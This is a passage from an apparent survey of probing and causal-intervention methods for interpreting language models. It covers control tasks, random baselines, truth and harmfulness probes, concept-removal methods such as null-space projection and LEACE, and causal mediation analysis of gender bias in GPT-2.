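The researchers labeled tense with an automatic parser and simple rules, which agreed with an established set of labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got into the past-tense data. An artificial task avoids this problem. The premises and hypotheses were strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and a hypothesis counted as entailed if it began with the same letter as the premise. The researchers inserted a *c* after the first letter in a random half of the strings, so it had no connection to the answer. A probe could still tell whether a string contained a *c*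 well above chance. Networks with smaller internal states kept less of this useless information, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps details of its input that it doesn't need.

These were small recurrent networks, and the researchers left transformers to later work. But one clear case is enough to show that a model does not necessarily rely on a property just because a probe can find it. Ravichander and colleagues point out that evidence against use is easier to get, because a model that does its task equally well after an intervention suppresses a property did not need that property.

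### Datasets that stand in for tasks

Researchers describe probing results by task, such as translation or part-of-speech tagging, but they test only particular datasets. Belinkov notes that they have rarely studied how the choice of dataset, for either the original model or the probe, affects the results. Models also tend to differ in both design and training data, so comparing two trained models does not show which design is better.

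*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes trained to predict language learners' proficiency from their writing and scored by their agreement with the actual grades. On text from the same collections as the training data, the probes beat the baseline by 0.141 on average. On other collections, the margin was 0.043. The probes seemed to have learned features that happened to correlate with the grades, such as the language or topic of a text.

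One remedy is to build a control from those incidental features. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to look for signs that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. This involves distinguishing two sets of questions, which may also differ in wording or style. The method therefore requires comparing the probes with the strongest classifier the researchers can build from surface differences alone, as well as with a random-label control.

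### Properties chosen in advance

A probe can only find properties that a researcher chose to look for. In practice, this limits most studies to properties that linguists already consider relevant and for which labelled text exists, often only in English. Belinkov found one isolated attempt to loosen this limit, in which Julian Michael and colleagues used a method that formed its own clusters of states. Some clusters matched known categories, such as whether a word refers to a person, and others matched none of the usual labels.

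Some newer probes define the property through prompts. A researcher runs a model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as requests it refuses and requests it answers, and uses the difference between the average internal states as the probe. According to *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), researchers have not adopted control tasks for these probes. Such a probe has no weights to train on the test set, so memorisation is not the main worry. The paper adds a second control, which replaces the measured direction with random ones.

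### Dead salmons and random networks

Méloux and colleagues turned the comparison with random networks into a formal statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* networks of the same design with random weights. If *k* of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

For instance, if 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get *p* below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one.

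Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing experiments, each with 100 random networks. In the first, linear probes used BERT's internal states to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random networks, although the later layers came closer to doing so. The second experiment probed for parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers passed. The researchers caution that the other layers also contain information about parts of speech. Much of it is already in the word vectors and survives passing through random layers, while the test measures what the trained network adds.

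The third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and trained a linear probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random networks kept the trained word vectors, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the random layers, the figure was about 38%. The trained model did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by its last layers. The model builds up some knowledge of geography, but comparing it with guessing would greatly exaggerate how much of that knowledge the layers contribute.

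The problem extends beyond probes. Heap and colleagues found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite internal states as combinations of a few learned features, also produce features that look meaningful in random networks. Méloux and colleagues use a small example to explain why causal experiments can also mislead. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the behaviour and may report A as the mechanism, but switching off A gives equally good evidence for B. To see that both matter, a researcher has to set each neuron to 1 in turn while the input is 0 and check that the output changes.

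Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers state in advance which behaviour they want to explain, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them, along with how much the result varies between data samples and random seeds. The random comparison should match the claim, because resetting a single block of layers tests something different from resetting the whole network. Most of these checks take little compute because they don't require retraining the original model. They make it harder to present one of several explanations as the only one, though they don't guarantee a unique explanation.

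### What a controlled probe supports

Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a model's internal states are hard to justify, but that better controls and measures allow relative claims. For example, Voita and Titov's results support the claim that, for their data and probes, parts of speech are easier to extract from trained ELMo than from a version with random upper layers. Showing that ELMo uses parts of speech to predict words would require an intervention.

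Control tasks test whether a probe's positive finding is trustworthy, but not whether a negative one is meaningful, as *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out. The paper calculates how strong a signal must be for a linear probe to detect it. A low score from a linear probe shows at most that the property is not linearly available at the layer tested.

*Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) follows Belinkov's recommendations and uses linear probes to test whether language models can classify sequences of measurements. The baseline is the score on a language model with random weights. The researchers present their results as evidence of what the internal states contain and make no claim about how the model makes its decisions.

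## Probes that detect errors and unexpressed knowledge

The early probes predicted labels that linguists had given to a text. Newer probes at the Technion predict whether the model's own answer is true. The researchers ask a language model questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a probe to predict the mark from the model's internal states. Such a probe could warn users about false answers, as Belinkov aims to do, but only if it works on questions unlike those in its training data.

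### Where in an answer the signal is

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested two versions each of the open models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The models answered questions from ten datasets in their own words, for example "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". Earlier researchers had mostly probed the last token of the response or of the question. Orgad and colleagues also probed the "exact answer tokens", which determine whether the answer is correct (here, "Hartford"). They used a language model to find these tokens automatically.

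They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The table shows results for the instruction-tuned versions of both models on trivia questions, on WinoBias (which tests whether a model matches pronouns to the right occupation) and on maths problems:

| Method | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, WinoBias | Mistral, maths | Llama, trivia | Llama, WinoBias | Llama, maths |
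|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model if its answer is right | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Lowest output score among the exact answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe, last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

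The probe on the exact answer token did best in every column, beating the probe on the last token of the response by between 0.02 and 0.18. The middle and later layers usually gave the best results.

The probe on the last token of the question scored 0.72 or more before the model had begun its answer. Since there was no answer yet, the probe probably detects whether the model tends to get such questions right. The later probes may succeed partly by detecting the same thing.

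The researchers also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes to recognise each pattern from the model's internal states for a single answer. The probes easily recognised questions that drew many different answers (AUC 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models). They were much worse at recognising questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). This weakness matters for a warning system, because a user who asks again will get the same false answer and may take the repetition as evidence that it is correct.

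### Probes on new data

Orgad and colleagues next trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. They reported the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, so a signal still counted if it pointed the opposite way in the new data, and no result could fall below 0.5. Most results were above 0.5, and earlier researchers had read similar results as evidence that models encode truth in one universal way. But in most cases, the lowest output score among the exact answer tokens, which needs no probe, did about as well as the probes. Probes had a clear advantage mainly between datasets that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense.

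The researchers concluded that a model has several encodings of truth, each tied to a skill. The transfer scores alone don't rule out that each probe instead learned incidental features of its own dataset, which would also transfer best to similar datasets.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found strong evidence that a related kind of probe, which classifies requests to a model as harmful or harmless, relies on incidental features. They tested seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Accuracy was above 98% on unseen requests from the same datasets as the training data. It was between 0% and 43% on two new sets of harmful requests, but 79% to 95% on a new set of harmless ones, so the probes labelled most unfamiliar requests harmless whether or not they were.

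To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It scored 84% to 100% on data like its training data, close to the probes' scores. They then had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless by replacing the dangerous words while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these edited requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%. The probes had evidently learned the typical phrasing of requests in the harmful datasets. They also reacted to single words, and labelled 40% to 80% of harmless questions like "How to kill a Python process" as harmful.

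When asked directly whether a request was harmful, three of the models were right at least 96% of the time. So these models could make the distinction, but the probes had failed to detect it. Researchers are still trying to make such probes generalise, for example in *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026).

Harmfulness and truth are different properties, so these results do not show that truth probes rely on phrasing. They do show that a probe can score near 100% on familiar data while having learned almost nothing about the property it is meant to detect. Orgad and colleagues guarded against this by testing transfer and by comparing their probes with output scores, and their claim that there is no universal signal rests on both.

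### Right answers that the model does not give

A harder test is to have the probe choose between several answers to the same question, because a probe that only detects hard questions can't tell those answers apart. Orgad and colleagues had their probe pick one of 30 sampled answers and compared its choice with the model's default answer, a random pick and the most frequent answer. The probe made little difference where the model was mostly right. Where the model was usually wrong or gave inconsistent answers, the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some cases. The researchers inferred that a model can encode which answer is correct and still give a wrong one.

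In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, a group from the Technion and Google Research that includes Orgad, Belinkov and Reichart, gave this idea a formal definition. They start from a question, a set of plausible answers and a scoring method that gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that method, is

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

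If *K* = 1, the model has perfect knowledge of the fact by that method. The full definition also averages over different phrasings of the question, but the experiments used one phrasing to save computation.

A scoring method is external if it uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, and internal if it can also use the model's internal states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a higher average *K* than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

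One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called B58. Gemma 2 9B produced one correct answer, "Volvo", and four wrong ones. The researchers added the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", which the model had never produced. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones makes eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them ordered three pairs correctly, so *K* was 0.375. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 0.625, and a linear probe on its internal states gave 1.

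In this example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465, "Volvo" 0.080 and the highest-ranked wrong answer 0.065. Read as probabilities, these scores rate every candidate as more likely wrong than right. "Perfect knowledge" here means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, which is weaker than recognising a true answer on its own.

The full study covered about 1,700 questions on four subjects: who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. The researchers chose these because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and used another language model to mark them.

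The probe gave a higher average *K* than any of the three external methods for every model and subject. The average relative gap was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small largely because asking it to check an answer worked well. Asking the model to check an answer was the best external method throughout, so the models were better at recognising correct answers than at producing them.

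For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the reference answer to the candidates, and for 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer even though the model had never generated a correct answer. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

The practical gain from the probe was small. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%, but a real system wouldn't have the reference answer.

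### What could explain the gap

Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions against misleading probe scores. Many earlier studies trained probes on invented wrong answers, to which a model usually assigns low probability, so a probe could succeed by measuring probability instead of truth. Gekhman and colleagues used wrong answers that the model itself had produced. They trained mostly on questions the model answered correctly by default, so that the probe would learn to compare answers and not just detect when the model didn't know the answer. They also removed factual overlap between the training and test data, and checked 1,080 of the marking model's decisions by hand.

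They did not report a control with random labels or an untrained model. They also tested the probe only on the four subjects covered by its 2,000 training questions. Probes transferred badly in the earlier Technion study, so this result may not hold for other subjects.

The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of marked answers, whereas the external methods had no training. The definition requires an internal method to beat every possible external one, but the study tested only three. A classifier trained on external signals might narrow the gap.

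A text-only classifier would have been another useful comparison. In the Volvo example, both correct answers repeat a word from the question, and a probe could have learned that this often happens with manufacturers. Such cues are less likely to explain why the probe also came out ahead on questions about who married whom. The explanation that the probe only measures probability doesn't fit either, because the probe gave its top rank to some correct answers that the model almost never produces.

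### Which steps of a reasoning chain matter

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), including Ashuach and Belinkov of the Technion, asked whether a probe can identify which sentences in the chain the answer depends on. They studied five open models on two sets of maths problems, keeping only problems that the model solved with its reasoning and usually failed without it.

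They defined a step's importance by whether it could be removed. A shortened chain had to lead the model to the right answer in at least four of five attempts, and the remaining text had to stay reasonably probable for the model. The researchers first removed steps with little influence on the path to the answer and labelled them "removable". They measured influence with gradients, which show how much a small change in one step would alter the probabilities of later steps. They then tried to delete the remaining steps one at a time and labelled those they could not remove "important". Steps deleted in this second stage got no label.

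The important steps made up between 18% and 31% of the text the model needed to reach the answer. Removing steps in random order usually left a set only two to four percentage points larger, and for one model on one dataset the set was smaller. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the steps from the text, it did worse than random order in every case.

The researchers then trained a probe on equal numbers of important and removable steps, so guessing would give 50%. The probe had a small hidden layer and took as input the states from all layers, averaged over the tokens of a step. Its accuracy was 80% to 84%, even though the states could contain nothing about later steps. When the model processed each step without the preceding text, accuracy fell to 57% to 76%. Gemini, which saw the full chain but had no training for the task, scored at most 60%.

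This study ran more of the controls from probing research. With random labels, the probe scored 50%, as expected. With labels from the random-order removal, it scored 75% to 83%, so it was not just recovering the gradient scores that had produced the original labels. Probes on an untrained model scored above chance but below the real probes, as did a regression on visible features such as a step's length, position and number of arithmetic symbols.

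The researchers conclude that internal states contain more information about importance than the text does. As with the earlier probes, the difference can only be in how easily a classifier can extract that information. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) supports this weaker claim. It used a different measure of importance and found that language models trained to judge steps from the text did reasonably well on incorrect solutions but poorly on correct ones.

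When a second model read the first model's reasoning, a probe on the second model's states predicted which steps mattered to the first about as well as a probe on the first model's own states. The probes therefore seem to detect a property of the reasoning that any capable reader encodes, rather than a model's special knowledge of its own calculation, which complicates the use of "know" in the title.

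Both of the study's datasets consist of maths problems, and the researchers did not train a probe on one and test it on the other. They left out steps of middling importance, which made the task easier, and split the individual steps between training and evaluation, so steps from the same solution could end up in both. They also reported each probe's best accuracy on the evaluation data over 30 rounds of training, which tends to make the figure slightly too high.

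At least one related signal does transfer to new kinds of task. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop writing. Their probes identified the stages before and after this step, including on kinds of reasoning task that were not in the training data. Stopping the model once it had settled shortened its reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

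## Removing a concept and measuring the change in behaviour

Controls on a probe can't show that the model uses the property the probe finds. In 2020, researchers at Bar-Ilan and the Technion tested this more directly by deleting a property from the model's states and measuring how much the model's predictions changed.

### Iterative null-space projection

Deleting a property is difficult because nobody knows in advance which parts of a vector of 768 numbers encode it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used probes to find them. Their method, iterative null-space projection, starts with a linear probe. For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, the probe has one weight vector *θ*, and its prediction depends on the dot product of *θ* with the state *h*. The researcher subtracts from every state the part that lies along *θ*:

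*h′* = *h* − (*θ* · *h* / *θ* · *θ*) *θ*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *θ* is (3, 4) and *h* is (2, 1). Then *θ* · *h* is 10 and *θ* · *θ* is 25, so the researcher subtracts 0.4 times *θ* from *h* and gets (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with *θ* is 0. After the researcher makes the corresponding subtraction for every state, all the dot products with *θ* are 0, so the probe can no longer be used to distinguish singular from plural. The vectors whose dot product with *θ* is 0 form the probe's null space.

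Removing one direction is rarely enough, because several directions may each encode part of the property. Researchers therefore train a new probe on the altered states, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. If the property has many labels, each round can remove one direction per label.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove gender from fixed word vectors, using words with strong male or female associations. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy was 49.3% after 35 rounds of removal. A classifier with a hidden layer still reached 85.0%, so the vectors retained gender information that linear classifiers could not detect.

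### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, including Goldberg, applied the method to BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They deleted one linguistic property at a time from the states of the last layer, then had the model predict words from what remained. In the main experiment the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any deletion.

The researchers added two controls. Deleting directions from a model's internal state damages it regardless of what they encode, so they first deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. For the second control, they attached the correct labels to the altered states as a short extra vector and retrained the output step. If accuracy did not recover, the deletion had removed more than the property being studied.

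| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
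| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

A probe found the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, 26 points better than guessing the most common label, yet removing this property very slightly improved BERT's predictions. For types of name, the probe beat guessing by only 7 points, but removing the property lowered BERT's accuracy by 11 points. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't mean that removing the property will greatly reduce BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues also found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in BERT's accuracy (p = 0.871), although six properties are too few to test this well.

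The size of a loss in accuracy is harder to interpret. For grammatical relations, the method deleted 738 of the state's 768 dimensions, and deleting as many random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. The clearest evidence that the model uses a concept is for coarse part of speech. Deleting it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by less than 5, and accuracy recovered fully once the labels were restored.

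The researchers repeated the tests with the target word hidden, as in BERT's training. Word accuracy was 57.0% before they removed anything. It fell to 33.3% when they removed coarse part of speech and to 54.6% when they removed random directions. Accuracy dropped most on small closed classes of words. It fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

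Deletions at earlier layers showed that the layer where a probe scores best is a poor guide to where the model depends on a property. When the word was visible to BERT, probes recovered its coarse part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but deleting that information did the most damage at layer 11, with a drop of 41 points. When the word was hidden, deletion did the most damage around layers 3 and 12, although probes recovered part of speech accurately only towards the last layers.

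### Changing a state instead of deleting from it

An earlier intervention had led to a more favourable view of probes. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied a recurrent language model that often chose the wrong verb form when other nouns stood between the subject and the verb. They trained probes to predict from the model's states whether the verb should be singular or plural. Just after the subject, they compared the probe's prediction with the correct answer and used the gradient of the probe's error to move the state a small step in the direction that reduced the error fastest. They then ran the model on the rest of the sentence.

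After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". The change made "suggests" clearly more probable. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% over the whole test, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The model's other predictions hardly changed. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can find features the model actually uses.

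Belinkov presents the conclusion of Elazar and colleagues as contrary to that of Giulianelli and colleagues. The two are compatible as stated, because Giulianelli and colleagues showed that a probe found a feature the model uses, while Elazar and colleagues showed that probes do not always do so. The experiments also tested different things. Giulianelli and colleagues pushed the model's state towards the right answer, which shows that its later steps respond to that direction. Elazar and colleagues deleted information to see whether the model could do without it. They also measured word prediction in general, which may not require phrase boundaries, whereas choosing a verb form requires knowing the subject's number.

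In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) combined the two designs. They used null-space projection to delete grammatical number from BERT, then tested its choice of verb form. Deletion harmed performance, and they concluded that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number. So deletion supports the 2018 study's conclusion when the property and the test are the same.

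Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT uses separate encodings of number for nouns and verbs. Information about number passes from the noun to the verb between the third and eighth layers, mostly through other words in the sentence.

### CausaLM

At the Technion, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, addressed a problem that deletion alone does not solve. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much adjectives affect a classifier that judges whether news articles are positive or negative. If writers choose harsher adjectives for some politicians than for others, comparing articles with different adjectives also compares articles about different politicians, and deleting everything that correlates with adjectives may also delete information about the politician.

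Their method makes a second copy of BERT and trains it further to forget one concept while keeping another. The quantity that training minimises is

*L* = *L*(words) + *L*(sentences) + *L*(control) − *λ* · *L*(concept)

The first two terms are BERT's errors on its original tasks, filling in missing words and judging whether one sentence follows another. *L*(control) is the error of a classifier that predicts the concept to protect, such as the politician. *L*(concept) is the error of a classifier that predicts the concept to forget, and *λ* sets its weight. This part of the training is adversarial. The concept classifier is trained to reduce its error, while BERT is trained to increase it because the term has a minus sign, until BERT's states no longer help the classifier.

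The researchers then train one classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered copy, and give both the same texts. For each text, they add up the absolute differences between the two classifiers' output probabilities. If the first classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the sum is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. They average these sums over all test texts to estimate the effect of the concept.

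To check their estimates of a concept's effect, Feder and colleagues built datasets in which they could edit the text. One contains 33,738 sentences made from templates, which a classifier sorts by mood. For "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", the gender counterfactual is the same sentence about Dan, with "he" for "she". For race, they swapped in a name more common among African Americans or European Americans. They also deleted the adjectives from film and product reviews. The true effect is the change in the original classifier's output when the text is edited. They ran each test on balanced data and on data in which the concept correlated with the correct label.

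| Concept | Data | True effect | CausaLM | Plain comparison of texts with and without the concept | Null-space projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | not tested |
| Adjectives | Strong correlation | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | not tested |
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Strong correlation | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
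| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race | Strong correlation | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates were all within 0.039 of the true effect, whereas null-space projection greatly overestimated every effect. Feder and colleagues suggest that projection also removes information about other concepts, which CausaLM's control task protects. CausaLM's errors are small in absolute terms, but some are large relative to the effect being measured. Its estimate for race in the balanced data is over three times the true effect. The template sentences are also simple, and the researchers knew which second concept to protect because they had built the data.

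### CEBaB

Reichart's group then worked with researchers at Stanford and Ghent on a harder test, *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink et al., 2022). They paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect of the meal changed and the rest stayed the same. For instance, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or absent. Five people labelled each of the resulting 15,089 texts, and the majority label matched the intended change for 99% of the edits.

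The researchers trained BERT to predict a review's star rating and recorded how its output changed between a review and its edited version. They then used six explanation methods, including CausaLM and null-space projection, to predict the change without using the edited text. A method's error was the distance between its predicted change and the real change for each text, averaged over all texts.

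As a baseline, the researchers picked a different original review whose four aspects matched those of the edited text, and used BERT's output on it as the prediction. This baseline beat almost every method. Null-space projection tied with it on one measure, which considers only the direction of the change, not its size. CausaLM did worse than null-space projection, the reverse of their order in the CausaLM study.

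Some of the gap arises because the baseline was given the aspect that changed and its new value, while CausaLM and null-space projection were not and can only estimate the effect of removing a concept. Abraham and colleagues also suggest that methods do better when they stay close to the original model. Null-space projection intervenes on that model, whereas CausaLM trains a new one, so its estimate partly describes the new model instead of the original. An average effect is also easier to estimate than the effect on a single review, because errors on individual texts can cancel out.

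Later work has moved towards training on counterfactual texts. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes a second model that learns to imitate the original on real reviews and approximate counterfactuals. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for large language models, still cites CEBaB's finding that many popular methods do no better than naive matching.

### Incomplete removal and collateral damage

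Ravfogel and colleagues point out that deleting the linear information about a property is enough if the next step is a linear layer, because that layer can't use any other kind. If the deletion happens earlier in the network, later neurons may rebuild the property from what is left. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers while the word was visible, probes on later layers recovered most of it.

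Null-space projection can also delete features that merely correlate with the concept, because the probe it relies on gives weight to them. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that probes do this even in a setup designed to favour them. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes mean projection, which uses the direction between the groups' average states and needs only one projection, whereas null-space projection needs many. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for the removal. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), LEACE removes all linear information about the concept with the smallest average squared change to the states, and deletes at most one direction for a property with two values.

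*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the original BERT tests with these methods. The table gives word accuracy after deletion, with the matching random control in brackets. Accuracy before deletion was 94.1%.

| Property | Null-space projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
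| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With null-space projection, deleting random directions lowered BERT's performance more than deleting grammatical relations or detailed parts of speech did, so the method gives no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. The newer methods do give such evidence, because deleting the property always lowered performance more than the random control did. But the losses are far smaller than in 2020. Deleting detailed part of speech lowered BERT's performance by 23 to 29 points instead of 82, so most of the original loss came from damage to other information.

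Switching a property to its other value may be more reliable than deleting it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024, *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*) used separate probes to check how fully an intervention changed its target property and how much it disturbed another. In BERT, every switching method they tested was more reliable than both deletion methods at every layer, though no method was reliable throughout the network. The deletion methods were null-space projection and one successor; the study did not test mean projection or LEACE.

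Any of these changes can also produce a state that the model never reaches when it reads ordinary text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes "hidden pathways", parts of the network that are inactive on natural states but become active after an intervention and affect the output. A change in behaviour could then come from a mechanism the model does not normally use.

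In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) developed a test for whether a successful intervention depends on unusual activity in individual units, and applied it to interventions that swap parts of a model's internal states, not to deletion. In the older models GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on such activity. In one setting with the newer Qwen2.5-7B, where the task was again to choose the right verb form, the figure was about 30%.

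## Causal mediation analysis of gender bias

Removing a concept from a whole layer can show that a model depends on it, but not which neurons or attention heads carry it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) used a method from causal inference to measure how much single components contribute to gender bias in GPT-2. The paper was written by researchers at Harvard, Salesforce, the Technion and Tel Aviv University. Belinkov was one of three joint first authors, and Daniel Nevo of Tel Aviv was a co-author.

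### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

The method comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. A trial that compares treated with untreated patients measures only the two effects combined.

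To measure the drug's effect through aspirin, a doctor would withhold the drug but give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken while on the drug. The resulting change in health is the natural indirect effect. To measure the natural direct effect, the doctor would give the drug but hold each patient's aspirin at the amount they would take without it.

"Natural" means that each patient takes aspirin according to their own habits instead of a dose fixed for everyone. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero, because they would take no aspirin without the drug. If the doctor gave everyone a fixed dose of aspirin, the drug would appear to work. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), James Robins and Sander Greenland had defined the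 same quantity in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect, and Pearl renamed it.

Natural effects are hard to measure in people. The doctor would have to see how much aspirin a patient takes while on the drug, then observe the same patient as if the treatment had never happened. This problem doesn't arise with a trained language model, because a researcher can run it on the same sentence any number of times and change one component in each run.

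### From patients to sentences

In the gender study, the sentence takes the place of the drug, a component of the model takes the place of the aspirin, and the health outcome is a ratio of two probabilities:

*y*(*u*) = *p*(anti-stereotypical word | *u*) / *p*(stereotypical word | *u*)

For the prompt *u* = "The nurse said that", the stereotypical next word is "she" and the anti-stereotypical one is "he". The model assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio *y* was 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14. A value of 1 would mean the two words were equally likely.

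The intervention replaces "nurse" with "man". For "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she", so *y* was about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in *y*:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To split this into two routes, let *z* be the value of one component, and write *y*(nurse, *z* from man) for the ratio when the model reads the nurse sentence but the component has the value it takes in the man sentence. Then

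natural direct effect = *y*(man, *z* from nurse) / *y*(nurse, *z* from nurse) − 1

natural indirect effect = *y*(nurse, *z* from man) / *y*(nurse, *z* from nurse) − 1

Vig and colleagues average each effect over all prompts.

### Patching one neuron

In this study, a neuron is one of the numbers in an internal state, so the smallest GPT-2 has 768 per token at each layer. These are separate from the 3,072 neurons inside each feed-forward layer. To find the indirect effect of, say, neuron 200 at layer 3, the researchers run the model on "The man said that" and save that neuron's value at "man". They then run it on "The nurse said that", replace neuron 200's value at "nurse" with the saved one, let the remaining layers compute as usual, and record the probabilities of "he" and "she".

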